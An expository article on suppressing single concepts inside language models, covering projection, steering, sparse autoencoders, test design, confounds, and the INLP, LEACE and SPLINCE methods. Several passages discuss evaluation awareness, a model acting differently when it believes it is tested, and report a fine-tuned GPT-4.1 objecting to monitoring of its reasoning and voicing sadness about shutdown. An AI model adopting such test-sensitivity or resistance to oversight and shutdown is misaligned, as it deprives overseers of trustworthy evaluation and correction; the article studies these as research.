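# Suppressing one concept inside a language model: how precise it can be, and how to check it

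## What it means to suppress a concept inside a model

Concept suppression is an edit to a language model that stops it from using one concept, such as firearms or the idea that the current conversation is a test. The edit changes either the model's activations, the vectors of numbers it computes for each token (a word or a piece of a word), or its weights, the trained numbers used to compute those vectors. By contrast, an instruction such as "do not discuss guns" changes what the model writes but leaves any internal representation of guns in place.

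People suppress concepts for three reasons. A developer may want to remove knowledge, such as how to build a weapon, so that the model cannot reveal it however cleverly a user asks. An evaluator may want to see how a model behaves without some belief, for instance whether it still behaves well when nothing inside it represents that it is being tested. A researcher may want to find out what causes a model's answer. If suppressing a concept changes the answer, the concept probably contributed to it, which observing the activations alone could not have shown.

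### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector and passes that vector through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from the vectors of other tokens, and a block of artificial neurons called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each token's vector separately. Each block computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. Researchers call this vector the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) points out that, at any depth, the residual stream is the original token vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector into a score for every possible next token.

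This design makes suppression possible because later layers take their input from the stream, so an edit at one layer reaches every layer after it. Content also stays in the stream unless a later layer subtracts it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that certain neurons and attention heads do this by reading part of the stream and writing out its negative. A researcher who suppresses a concept also subtracts content, but by editing the stream from outside the model. Later layers can still write the concept back in, from other tokens or from a part of the vector that the edit missed.

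### Directions, subspaces and superposition

An activation of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. A direction is a line through that space, given by a vector u of length one, and the dot product u·h measures how far an activation h extends along it. A subspace is the flat space spanned by one or more directions, such as the plane spanned by two. Researchers look for directions rather than individual coordinates because the residual stream's coordinates are arbitrary. Rotating the whole space, along with every matrix that acts on it, would give the same model.

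The idea that concepts lie along directions is called the linear representation hypothesis. It can be written as h ≈ x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + …, where wᵢ is the direction of concept i and xᵢ is how strongly the text expresses it. The best-known early evidence came from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives a reason to expect this in neural networks generally. Most of the arithmetic in these networks is linear, and a neuron in the next layer can detect a concept in a single step if the concept lies along a direction.

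The linear representation hypothesis holds for many concepts and fails for some. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, argue that it can be tested only for a stated model, layer, concept and set of texts. Their best example is a small model trained on records of Othello games. Linear classifiers trained on its activations to distinguish black pieces from white ones were 62–75% accurate. When researchers trained them to distinguish "my piece" from "your piece" instead, accuracy rose to 99% at the fourth of seven layers. The model did represent the board linearly, but not in the terms the researchers first tried. Someone trying to suppress "firearms" could likewise define the concept differently from how the model represents it.

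Some concepts need more than one direction to represent them. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week as a circle, and that Mistral 7B uses this circle for sums such as "two days after Monday". *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) disputes the circle and argues for seven discrete spokes. Under either account, removing a single direction would not remove the weekdays from the model.

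A space of n dimensions holds only n directions at right angles to one another, and a language model plausibly has to represent far more concepts than that. In superposition, a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this by training tiny networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network gave each of the two most important ones its own axis and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network kept all five and arranged them as a pentagon. The overlap causes interference, meaning that a measurement of one feature also picks up a little of any overlapping feature that is present. Rare features seldom occur together, so the benefit of storing more of them outweighs the interference.

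Crowding forces some overlap between concept directions, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) quotes a classical lower bound for the worst pair. With d directions in m dimensions, some pair must have a cosine of at least √((d − m)/(m(d − 1))) in absolute value, where 1 means the directions coincide and 0 means they are at right angles. For a million concepts in 4,096 dimensions, the bound is only about 0.016, so crowding alone need not make suppression imprecise. Large overlaps, where they exist, more likely come from concepts that are related in meaning or often appear in the same texts. It is somewhat uncertain whether all of this carries over to real models, because nobody has a list of a trained model's true features to check against, and *Toy Models of Superposition* calls it very unclear what would generalise.

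### Projecting a concept out

The simplest suppression is a projection. Let the columns of a matrix U be directions of length one, at right angles to each other, that span the concept's subspace. Then UUᵀh is the part of the activation that lies inside the subspace, and the edit subtracts it:

h' = h − UUᵀh

For a single direction u, this becomes h' = h − (u·h)u. The new activation h' has no component along u, whatever the text was. Choosing a good U is a separate problem, and closed-form erasure methods solve one version of it exactly.

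Suppose the target is firearms, and the direction for a neighbouring concept, hunting, has cosine 0.6 with it (an illustrative figure). We can choose axes so that firearms is u = (1, 0) and hunting is v = (0.6, 0.8). Projecting out u leaves v' = (0, 0.8), which reduces the squared length from 1 to 0.64. The edit has therefore removed 36% of hunting's squared length, which is the cosine squared. With several directions in U, the squared cosines add up, so a ten-dimensional firearms subspace removes more of firearms than a single line does, but it can also remove more of hunting and never removes less.

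Subspaces for different concepts overlap noticeably in real models. In *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026) measured the overlap between ten-dimensional concept subspaces in three small models, using the average squared cosine. The overlap was about 0.19 for sentiment and political leaning, 0.34 for sentiment and depression, and 0.50 for two closely related topics, abortion and LGBTQ rights. At 0.50, projecting out one topic's subspace removes, on average, half the squared length of the other's directions. Some of the overlap may come from structure that any two sets of English sentences share, so the figures are better for ranking pairs of concepts than for predicting how much suppressing one would damage the other.

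Damage to the geometry doesn't always change behaviour, because behaviour depends on what later layers compute from the vector, and they may not measure hunting along hunting's own direction. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) distinguishes the representation vector, which carries a concept into the activation, from the probe vector, which reads it out, and shows that the two can differ. In the example, a later layer that takes the dot product with v itself gets 1 before the projection and 0.64 after. A layer that uses (0, 1.25) gets 1 both before and after, because it doesn't use the component that was removed. A layer that uses (1.67, 0) relies entirely on that component, so it gets 1 before and 0 after. The same 36% loss can therefore leave a later layer's measurement of hunting unchanged or reduce it to zero.

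Garg and colleagues find that linear readout works only if each concept's probe vector is nearly at right angles to the other concepts' representation vectors. This is the harmless case, (0, 1.25), but it protects the neighbour only if the researcher projects out the target's representation vector. Probe vectors of different concepts may be strongly correlated, so projecting out the target's probe vector instead can distort the neighbour's reading whenever the target is present.

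The cosine is an imperfect guide to the harm for two more reasons. First, later layers are not linear, so a weakened signal may fall below a threshold and vanish, or stay above it and work as before. Second, a cosine depends on how angles are measured. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) shows that the angles between vectors inside an attention head can change without changing anything the model does, so cosines there are uninformative about the model. This objection does not apply to the residual stream, where most suppression happens. Still, a cosine of 0.6 is better treated as a reason to test hunting than as an estimate of the harm.

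### Probes, steering and sparse autoencoders

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to detect a concept from activations. It is usually linear, computing w·h + b, and a positive result means the concept, such as firearms, is present. Probes take little compute, and most people use them to first locate a concept. Lee and colleagues stress that a successful probe shows that the information is there, but not whether the model uses it. A failed linear probe is only weak evidence that the information is absent. Shi and colleagues analyze two rare features that share one dimension, where one raises the value and the other lowers it. The best linear readout never explains more than half of either feature's variance, while a readout with a simple threshold recovers both almost perfectly as the features become rarer.

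Steering adds a multiple of a direction v to the activations h while the model runs, giving h' = h + αv. Researchers commonly get v by averaging the activations over texts that express the concept and subtracting the average over matched texts that do not. A negative α suppresses the concept, but whereas projection removes however much of the concept is present, negative steering subtracts the same amount every time, even from text unrelated to the concept. Subtracting too little leaves some of the concept in place, and subtracting too much pushes the activation in the opposite direction. Strong steering also tends to make the model's text degenerate. In tests by Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues, methods that add a vector produced degenerate text in 58% of outputs, against 13% for their own method, a soft projection that scales each direction by how much of the activation it carries.

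A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. No one has to name a concept in advance. For each activation, the SAE computes a strength for every entry in the dictionary, most of them zero, then multiplies each direction by its strength and adds the results. Training rewards it for reproducing the original activation with few nonzero strengths. Each entry is called a feature, and researchers label it by looking at the texts on which it is strong. A well-known feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, stood for the Golden Gate Bridge, and turning it up made the model write about the bridge. To suppress a concept, researchers clamp the strengths of its features to zero or below. This works only as well as the labels match the features, and they often match badly. SAEs may not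 be the only way to get such a dictionary. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the model's own MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as an SAE's.

### Three claims inside the word "precise"

Someone who reports suppressing a concept precisely may be claiming that the concept is gone, that the rest of the model is intact, or that the edit removed that concept and not something correlated with it. Often they give evidence for only one of these claims and leave the reader to assume the others.

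An intervention can remove a concept without preserving the rest of the model, or preserve the model without removing the concept. Setting every activation to zero removes the concept but also destroys all the model's other abilities. Projecting out one random direction from several thousand will most likely leave the model intact, including its knowledge of firearms. An intervention can also appear to succeed on both counts when it has removed something other than the intended concept. Suppose a researcher finds a "firearms direction" by comparing posts from a gun forum with articles about cookery. The direction might mostly carry the style of forum posts. After the projection, a probe trained on those same texts would fail, and scores on a general knowledge test would barely change. The researcher would conclude that only firearms had been removed, but the model could still explain how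 to load a rifle.

Shi and colleagues similarly distinguish claims about features in their scale, and they require separate evidence that a feature can be decoded, that its actual direction has been found, and that it drives behaviour.

Which claim matters most depends on the purpose of the suppression. A developer removing dangerous knowledge needs it to be gone, and may accept some loss of knowledge about chemistry or military history. An evaluator who suppresses "this is a test" can tolerate some trace of it, because weakening the belief may be enough to change what the model does. But removing the wrong thing would ruin the experiment. If the edited model starts to act recklessly, it may have stopped representing the test, or it may have lost some of its ability to predict consequences, and the evaluator can't tell which from the behaviour alone.

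## Deciding what the category includes and what counts as damage

To judge whether an edit removed only the concept of firearms, a researcher first has to decide what "firearms" covers. Before anyone makes the edit, the researcher should write a definition, sets of test questions and a rule for which losses count as damage. This work doesn't require access to the model.

Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, tried to erase several concepts, including guns, from two small open models. They define a concept as a group of features, examples or words that people can understand, that share a property, and that researchers can locate inside the model. Researchers locate the concept later, so at this stage its definition depends on the shared property, which can be wide or narrow. Firearms might include air rifles, artillery,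 water pistols or the law on gun ownership, depending on the purpose of the erasure. Gur-Arieh and colleagues mention a chatbot for children that should not discuss guns at all. But a developer who fears that a model will help people build untraceable weapons would remove knowledge of how to make guns and keep knowledge of gun law.

A definition can also change when someone turns it into data. To find the target "Culture of Greece" in Gemma 2, a Google model, Gur-Arieh and colleagues started from the words "Greek", "Greece" and "Athens" and kept a feature whose strongest associated words were all forms of "Greek". Those words apply to Greek politics and geography as well as Greek culture, so in practice the target was closer to Greece in general. They were stricter elsewhere, and counted a feature for sports as misaligned with the target "baseball".

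### Four sets of test questions

An edit can go wrong in several ways, and a single score mixes them together. A firearms test therefore needs four sets of questions.

| Set | Example questions | Correct result after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Target | How do you load a bolt-action rifle? | The model can no longer answer |
| Near neighbours (archery, fireworks, military history) | How does an archer allow for wind? | No change |
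| Shared words only ("magazine", "barrel", "shot") | How many gallons are in a barrel of oil? | No change |
| Distant material | Why do leaves turn red in autumn? | No change |

If the model loses archery, the edit probably removed something that guns share with other weapons. If it loses the oil barrel, the edit probably affected the word "barrel" itself, not just its gun-related meaning. If it loses the autumn leaves too, the damage is general, and an equally large edit in a random direction might have caused it as well.

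Near neighbours deserve the most effort, because a model can lose accuracy on them while keeping most of its general knowledge. One method that Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested left Gemma with 89% of its original score on MMLU, a broad exam of academic subjects, but only 54% of its original accuracy on subjects similar to the target.

Their test on similar subjects is easy to copy. They asked a language model for 100 simple questions, each with one correct answer, about a similar but different domain, such as *The Lord of the Rings* when the target was Harry Potter. They then divided the edited model's accuracy by the unedited model's, so that questions the model could not answer before the edit did not count as losses. They checked a random 5% of the questions by hand, but only for the accuracy of the answers. For firearms, someone should also check that each question is in the right set,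 since a language model asked for military history may well produce questions about rifles.

The neighbours should be as close to guns as possible without being guns. Crossbows have triggers and fireworks contain gunpowder, so they make a harder test than chess or gardening. The target set needs some questions that avoid the usual vocabulary, such as what a sheriff in a Western draws from his holster, because otherwise an edit that only blocks the word "gun" could pass.

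Each set also needs a part that nobody uses for tuning. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried 100 settings for each method and chose among them using questions that were not in the final test. With that many attempts, some setting is likely to look precise by luck on the questions used to choose it.

### Entailed loss and collateral damage

Removing a concept also removes the knowledge that depends on it. A model without the concept of a gun cannot explain how to load one. This is an entailed loss, meaning that nobody could have the knowledge without the concept. The model should still be able to explain how a spring stores energy, even though a spring pushes the cartridges up inside a rifle's magazine. If it can't, the edit has caused collateral damage.

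One way to sort the questions is to ask whether a well-educated person who had never heard of guns could answer them. This test works for questions about loading a rifle or about springs, but it is harder to apply to military history. Prussia beat Austria at the battle of Königgrätz in 1866 partly because its infantry had breech-loading rifles, which were faster to reload than the Austrians' rifles. The imagined person could know that Prussia won, but not why its infantry fired faster. If asked why Prussia won, she might mention railways and generalship but miss the rifles, and her answer would be half right. Nothing inside the model can settle whether losing the other half counts as damage.

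The researcher has to decide whether a category such as guns includes gun law, biathlon and the phrase "jump the gun". Reasonable people could disagree about each. It helps to label every question in advance as one the model should no longer be able to answer, one it should still answer, or one that doesn't count. Two people can label the questions separately and move any they disagree on into the last group. Readers should know how large that group is, because a large one means the category is vague.

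These labels mean little if the researcher assigns them after seeing the results. Suppose the model answered 90 of 100 military-history questions correctly before the edit and 70 after it. Nearly every European battle since the sixteenth century involved guns, so a researcher who wants a clean result could label most of the 20 lost answers entailed, while a critic could label all 20 damage.

Even a perfect linear erasure of one concept must remove part of any other concept correlated with it in the texts. This loss still counts as collateral damage as defined here, because nothing in the meaning of "gun" requires it.

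### Confounds in contrast data

The definition also determines which texts belong in the contrast data, the two groups of texts that researchers compare to find a concept's direction. Any difference between the groups other than the concept is a confound and can end up in the direction. Comparing gun-forum posts with cookery articles, for example, could add forum style to the direction, and differences in topic, length or wording can have the same effect. *Probing the Probes* (2025) calls a feature a spurious correlate if it predicts a concept without being causally necessary for it, and finds that probes often reach high accuracy while relying heavily on such features.

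Topic is the most obvious confound. *CG-Probes* (2026) describes probes that grade patients' questions to a hospital. Questions about liver metastases are easy to separate from questions about parking, so a probe can predict the grade from the topic alone. To prevent this, the paper pairs each question with a higher-graded one on the same topic, and keeps each cluster of topics entirely within the training data or entirely within the test data. For firearms, that could mean pairing a pistol robbery with a knife robbery, or a rifle hunt with a bow hunt. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) similarly takes its negative examples from sentences that are close in meaning but lack the concept.

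*Retrieval is Enough* (2026) gives a stricter recipe that uses 25 pairs of sentences. The sentences in each pair differ only in the word carrying the concept, so topic, style and length stay nearly constant. Sentence structure and subject matter vary from pair to pair, so the resulting direction does not depend on one kind of sentence.

Even so, a rifle is also louder and more modern than a bow, and it is made of metal. *Contrastive Projection* (2026) observes that a contrast between two items rarely isolates a single difference, and recommends averaging over several alternatives so that the unwanted differences cancel. Comparing "rifle" with "bow", "knife", "catapult" and "chainsaw" would leave less of the loudness and the metal in the direction than comparing it with "bow" alone.

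Labels can be wrong too. In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, about 72% of the pairs for one concept, exfiltration, originally had their positive and negative labels swapped. If a researcher averages the differences, and each pair differs by roughly the same vector d, the result is 0.28d − 0.72d = −0.44d. Projection would still remove the right direction, because −0.44d lies on the same line as d, but negative steering would strengthen the concept. *Geometric Evolution Maps* also acknowledges that its data may reflect how language models express a contrast rather than the concept itself, because language models wrote all the pairs.

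The wording of the prompts used to find a direction can matter as much as any of this. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) studied directions for evaluation awareness, the model's representation of being tested. Noël wrote six ways to present a prompt as an evaluation and six to present it as ordinary use, combined them into 36 pairs, and wrapped each pair around identical task text. Across ten small models, two directions from the same pair of wordings but different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, while directions from different pairs of wordings had a cosine of only 0.37. At a cosine of 0.37, projecting out one direction removes about 14% of the other's squared length, so suppressing "this is a test" using one wording could leave most of another wording's direction in place.

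A single task already gave almost the same direction as the full set, so more tasks wouldn't have helped. More wordings would help, because only 27% of the variance was common to all the directions, and almost all the rest came from the particular evaluation and deployment wordings. Noël designed his wordings to vary, so these figures apply to his set rather than to wordings in general. They also don't establish whether models represent being tested at all.

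Noël also examined a set of 400 prompts that other researchers had used to score such directions. A classifier that saw only which words each prompt contained separated the test prompts from the ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.993. AUROC is the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. Prompt length alone reached 0.595. The most useful words included "choice" and "choices" for the test prompts and "write" and "message" for the ordinary ones, because the test prompts were multiple-choice questions and the ordinary ones were real requests from users. A direction for multiple-choice format would therefore have scored well on this set.

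Anyone with contrast data can easily run the same check. For firearms, a word classifier will succeed whether or not the data are good, since texts about guns contain words like "rifle". The useful result is therefore the list of words the classifier relies on most. If forum slang is near the top, the data need rewriting.

### Separating a word from its meaning

Pairs that differ in only one word control for most confounds, but not for the word itself. If every positive example contains "rifle" or "magazine", the direction may encode those words as well as the idea of a gun.

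Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, measured how large this effect is. They took 407 nouns and verbs with at least two distinct meanings, such as "bank", and compared pairs of sentences covering all four combinations of same or different word and same or different meaning. For each pair, they measured how similar the MLP neuron activations were at the word in question. In all nine models, from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, the activations overlapped more for the same word with different meanings than for different words with the same meaning.

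They summarise the difference as a ratio:

R = (W − M) / (B − N)

Here W is the overlap when only the word is shared, M when only the meaning is shared, B when both are, and N when neither is. When R is 0, word and meaning matter equally, and when R is 1, word form accounts for everything. In GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, R fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, so later layers still depend on the word, but less than early ones do.

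Ait Hou and Hwa then looked for the directions that carry word form. For each of 62 words, they subtracted the average activation of a synonym from the average activation of the word, which should cancel the meaning and leave the word form. They found the main directions of variation among these differences and projected them out. Removing 20 dimensions, under 1% of the total, lowered R by 37% in GPT-2 (from 0.65 to 0.41, averaged over layers) and by 51% in Pythia-1B, another small model (from 0.59 to 0.29). The raw gap between W and M fell further, by about 61% and 66%. Removing 50 dimensions reversed the gap, so that synonyms overlapped more than different senses of one word did.

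This suggests that much of the word-form signal occupies a small space that a researcher can find and remove. But removing 20 dimensions left much of the signal in place. If the effects of word form and meaning simply add, as the study's checks suggest, word form supplies about 82% of their combined effect at an R of 0.65 and about 70% at an R of 0.41. The removal experiment also covered only two small models.

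Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) do not solve the problem. In GPT-2 and Pythia-410M, between 18% and 36% of the SAE features active on these words failed to distinguish their meanings, and a GPT-2 dictionary four times larger did no better. Suppressing a feature that seems to represent the magazine of a gun may therefore also damage the model's handling of fashion magazines.

The same design applies to firearms. The negative examples should use "magazine", "barrel" and "shot" in their other senses, and the positive examples should describe guns in many different words. The words alone then predict much less about which group a text belongs to, so a direction that separates the two groups has to depend more on meaning.

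### Consciousness, a concept without clear edges

Firearms are a fairly easy category to define, since most people agree about most examples, but consciousness is much harder. One proposal is to train a large model on text that never mentions consciousness and then see whether it describes inner experience anyway. If it did, the description could not simply be a copy of what people write about consciousness. Developers also filter training data to remove a dangerous capability while keeping a neighbouring one. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) gives the example of removing bioweapons while keeping biology research.

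The main objection to the proposal is that consciousness also appears in texts that are not about it. Characters in ordinary fiction want things, remember things and deceive each other, and first-person narrators report private thoughts. A filter strict enough to remove all this would remove most fiction and change the training data drastically. A looser filter would keep the fiction, but it would then be hard to claim that the model had never been trained on the idea. It is also unclear whether a filter should remove a biology textbook's description of how an organism reacts to a harmful stimulus.

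One suggested control is to first filter out an unrelated concept that is also hard to define, such as love. If consciousness and love reappear at about the same rate after filtering, the experiment shows how models rebuild missing concepts in general. Only a difference between the rates would suggest something particular to consciousness. Love is an imperfect control because writing about love describes a lot of inner experience, so removing it would also remove some of the evidence about consciousness. A second control that involves less feeling, such as justice, would help.

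Supporters of the proposal can reply that researchers could narrow the concept and filter out only explicit discussion, such as philosophy of mind, the word "qualia" and debates about whether machines are sentient. This is feasible, and explicit discussion may be all that an ordinary language model needs to claim inner experience. But the experiment would then test only the effect of removing explicit discussion. A model that still described inner experience might have learned to do so from the narrators of novels. The model would also be harder to test, because asking "are you conscious?" is useless if it has never seen the word "conscious". The questions would have to describe human intuitions without that vocabulary, for example the thought that one person might see red where another sees green.

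An edit to a trained model could target something narrower still, the model's claim that it is conscious. *Consciousness Cluster* reports an experiment that added this claim instead of removing it. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that normally denies being conscious, on 600 examples in which it said it was conscious and had feelings, while still calling itself an AI. They then tested 20 preferences that the examples never mentioned. The fine-tuned model expressed sadness about being shut down, objected to people monitoring its reasoning, expressed a wish for lasting memory and said it deserved moral consideration.

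A commenter replied that most of these changes follow obviously from the claim to be conscious, because a conscious being has moral worth, and moral worth brings a right to life, privacy and autonomy. But this argument needs moral premises that "I am conscious" does not contain, and someone could accept the claim and reject those premises. The same training also had weaker effects on two other models, and GPT-4.1 showed no clear change in whether it expressed a desire for a body. The changes look more like a set of associations learned from human writing than a strict consequence of one belief.

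Someone who suppressed the claim would face the same problem in reverse. If the edited model also cared less about being shut down, they could count that change as entailed by the suppression, but the target would then include moral status and self-preservation as well as the original claim. If they counted it as damage, the edit would have to separate ideas that the model may have learned together.

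## Removing a labelled concept with a projection

Once the texts are labelled, a researcher can use the labels to choose which subspace to project out. Several methods do this, and they differ in which directions they remove and what they guarantee afterwards.

### From difference of means to INLP

The simplest method, difference of means, takes the average activation over texts about firearms, subtracts the average over matched texts without them, and projects out the resulting direction. Steering commonly uses the same direction. A related method from 2016 took a gender direction for word vectors from pairs such as "he" and "she". *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) argued that a few hand-picked directions were not enough, because it found gender spread over dozens to hundreds of directions.

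An alternative is iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a linear classifier to predict the label, projects out the direction the classifier uses, and trains a new classifier on what remains. This repeats until no new linear classifier beats always guessing the most common label. For a label with two values, each round removes one dimension.

Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds of projection on vectors for 7,500 male-leaning, 7,500 female-leaning and 7,500 neutral words. A linear classifier's accuracy at telling male from female words fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85%. The initial 100% means little, because the labels came from each word's position along the "he" minus "she" direction.

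*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) later computed the difference of means over the labelled words and projected it out once. This hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the nearest neighbours of randomly chosen words less. INLP scored better on one test of biased word associations, so its extra rounds had some effect. But the number of rounds INLP needs is a poor measure of how many dimensions a concept occupies.

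### Linear guardedness

Activations linearly guard a label if no linear readout of them predicts the label better than a constant guess. The condition for this is zero covariance between the activations and the label. To see why, let z be 1 for firearms texts and 0 for the others, let p be the share of firearms texts, and let μ₁ and μ₀ be the average activations of the two groups. Then

Cov(h, z) = p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀)

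so the covariance is zero exactly when the two groups have the same average activation.

If the average activation is the same in both groups, any linear readout w·h + b has the same average score in both. Classifiers are normally trained with a convex loss, for which the average loss over a group is never lower than the loss at the group's average score. Replacing every score with the shared average therefore can't increase the loss. Since that average is a constant that doesn't depend on the individual activation, no linear readout has a lower loss than the best constant guess.

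Now suppose the averages differ. The readout s = (μ₁ − μ₀)·h is then higher on average for firearms texts, so s and z have nonzero covariance. Regressing z on s therefore reduces the squared error by Cov(s, z)²/Var(s), which is positive, so the label is not guarded. *LEACE* (2023) proves the equivalence for labels with any number of classes and for the log loss that most classifiers use.

Projecting out the exact difference of means therefore guards the label in a single step, whereas INLP guards it only once there are no more classifiers to train.

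The definition concerns loss, so some linear cut-offs can still predict the concept from guarded activations. Suppose one group always has the value 0 along some direction, while the other has −1 in 90% of cases and 9 in the rest. Both groups average 0, yet a cut-off at −0.5 classifies 95% of a balanced set correctly. Logistic regression would not find this cut-off, because its best solution here is a constant.

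### LEACE

Guardedness determines which direction an edit has to remove, but more than one edit can remove it. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the edit that makes the smallest mean squared change to the activations.

Suppose activations have two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, each with average 0 and variance 1, and the covariance between them is 0.8. Only x₁ covaries with the label. A linear edit that guards the label must send the direction (1, 0) to zero, so its output has the form (a·x₂, b·x₂) for some numbers a and b.

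The orthogonal projection used so far has a = 0 and b = 1. It outputs (0, x₂), and the mean squared change is the variance of x₁, which is 1.

LEACE chooses a and b to minimise the mean squared change:

(1 − 1.6a + a²) + (1 − b)²

The change is smallest, at 0.36, when a = 0.8 and b = 1, which gives the output (0.8·x₂, x₂). In effect, LEACE replaces x₁ with the best linear guess of x₁ from x₂. Since x₂ has no covariance with the label, neither does the guess.

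INLP does badly here. A least-squares classifier weights the coordinates as (1, −0.8), because subtracting 0.8·x₂ cancels the part of x₁ unrelated to the label. Projecting out (1, −0.8) leaves the line through (0.8, 1), along which the data still covaries with the label. A second round removes that line too, so both dimensions are lost.

For a label with two values, the general formula is

h' = h − δ · (δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)) / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)

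where δ = μ₁ − μ₀, μ is the overall average activation and Σ is the activations' covariance matrix. The direction Σ⁻¹δ is the one a least-squares classifier uses to detect the concept, and δ is the one along which the concept shifts the activation. LEACE measures the concept along Σ⁻¹δ and subtracts it along δ. Difference of means uses δ for both jobs, and INLP uses the classifier's direction for both. This is the distinction between probe vectors and representation vectors that Garg and colleagues drew.

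The choice of method can change what a researcher concludes about a model. *LEACE* repeats an experiment that erased part of speech (noun, verb and so on) from BERT, a 2018 Google language model, one layer at a time. INLP removed 360 dimensions in 20 rounds without fully erasing part of speech, whereas LEACE removed only 17 dimensions. The damage to BERT's predictions peaked at layer 6 with INLP but at layer 11 with LEACE, so the two methods would suggest different layers where BERT relies most on part of speech.

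LEACE also makes it practical to erase a concept at every layer, which stops later layers from reintroducing it. Researchers fit the edits in order, from the first layer to the last, because each edit changes the activations that the next layer receives. Erasing part of speech this way in LLaMA 7B, a Meta model, raised its prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Erasing random subspaces of the same size left the error at 0.69. SAL, an older orthogonal method that matches difference of means for a two-valued label, raised it to 3.24, which is worse than the 2.90 of a predictor that uses only token frequencies.

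Much of the gap between 1.73 and 3.24 is presumably collateral damage, since both methods target the same linear information. But part of speech is a very broad concept, and *LEACE* calls for tests on narrower ones. The method's guarantee is exact only for the texts used to fit the edit, so some of the concept can remain readable in new texts.

### The cost of correlation

Even the best possible edit must damage a neighbour that is correlated with the target in the data. Let z be the label for firearms and y the label for hunting, both rescaled to average 0 and variance 1, with correlation ρ. Then

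y = ρz + √(1 − ρ²)·e

where e is the part of hunting that is uncorrelated with firearms, also with variance 1. After a guarding edit, any linear readout s has zero covariance with z. Its covariance with hunting is therefore √(1 − ρ²)·Cov(s, e). The correlation between s and e can't exceed 1, so the squared correlation between s and y is at most 1 − ρ².

A linear readout of the guarded activations can therefore explain at most 1 − ρ² of hunting's variance, which is 64% at a correlation of 0.6 and 19% at 0.9. No method that achieves zero covariance can raise this limit, because the derivation assumes nothing else.

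Balanced data can raise this ceiling. Suppose half the texts involve guns, and hunting appears in 80% of the gun texts and 20% of the others. The correlation between guns and hunting is then 0.6. If the researcher instead collects texts so that hunting appears in half of each group, the correlation is 0 and the ceiling is 100%.

Balancing also removes hunting's contribution from the estimated direction. If guns add a vector g to the activation and hunting adds a vector v, the difference of means is g + 0.6v in the unbalanced data and g in the balanced data. But balancing doesn't change the angle between g and v. If they aren't orthogonal, projecting out g still removes part of v, and later layers may or may not depend on that part.

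The guarantee then covers only the balanced texts. In ordinary writing, guns and hunting still go together, so a probe could detect hunting and use it to predict that guns are likely. A researcher who wants the model to keep the concept of hunting has to accept this, because anyone who knows that a text is about hunting can make the same prediction without looking inside the model.

### SPLINCE

If the researcher also has labels for a neighbouring concept, the edit can protect it directly. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) introduces SPLINCE, a method that reduces the covariance between the activations and the target to zero and leaves the covariance between the activations and the neighbour unchanged. Among the edits that meet both conditions, SPLINCE uses the one that makes the smallest mean squared change to the activations.

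In the two-coordinate example, suppose hunting covaries equally with x₁ and x₂. LEACE outputs (0.8·x₂, x₂), whose first coordinate keeps only 80% of its original covariance with hunting. SPLINCE outputs (x₂, x₂), which preserves all of it and increases the mean squared change only from 0.36 to 0.40.

SPLINCE changes the representation much more when the target and neighbour are hard to tell apart. If hunting covaried ten times as strongly with x₁ as with x₂, SPLINCE would output (10·x₂, x₂), and the mean squared change would be 85. If hunting covaried with x₁ alone, no edit could meet both conditions.

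SPLINCE does not recover information that LEACE loses. In the example, both outputs contain only x₂. Holstege and colleagues prove that a linear classifier retrained without regularisation (a penalty on large weights) makes the same predictions after either edit. SPLINCE helps when nobody retrains the later layers, as is usual with a language model, because those layers keep their old weights and hunting still appears where it did before. Holstege and colleagues report better results with SPLINCE than with earlier methods on two datasets about gender and occupation.

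### Concepts that remain readable within groups

Guardedness is an average over all the texts, so a concept can still be readable within a subgroup. Ravfogel and colleagues warned in 2020 that gender might be hidden across a whole set of biographies but readable in those of nurses. In some of their experiments, they countered this by training each INLP classifier on a single profession. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that erasing a concept across all the texts leaves some of this leakage whenever the concept and the task are correlated and the task remains linearly readable.

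The hunting example shows why. Suppose a linear readout for hunting still works after the edit, and hunting texts score 1 point higher than other texts on average. Hunting makes up 80% of the gun texts and 20% of the non-gun texts, so this difference alone would put gun texts 0.6 points ahead. Guardedness requires gun and non-gun texts to have equal average scores. If the 1-point hunting gap is the same in both groups, then gun texts must score 0.6 points lower than non-gun texts on the same topic. Anyone who knows that a text is about hunting can use this shift to tell whether it involves guns.

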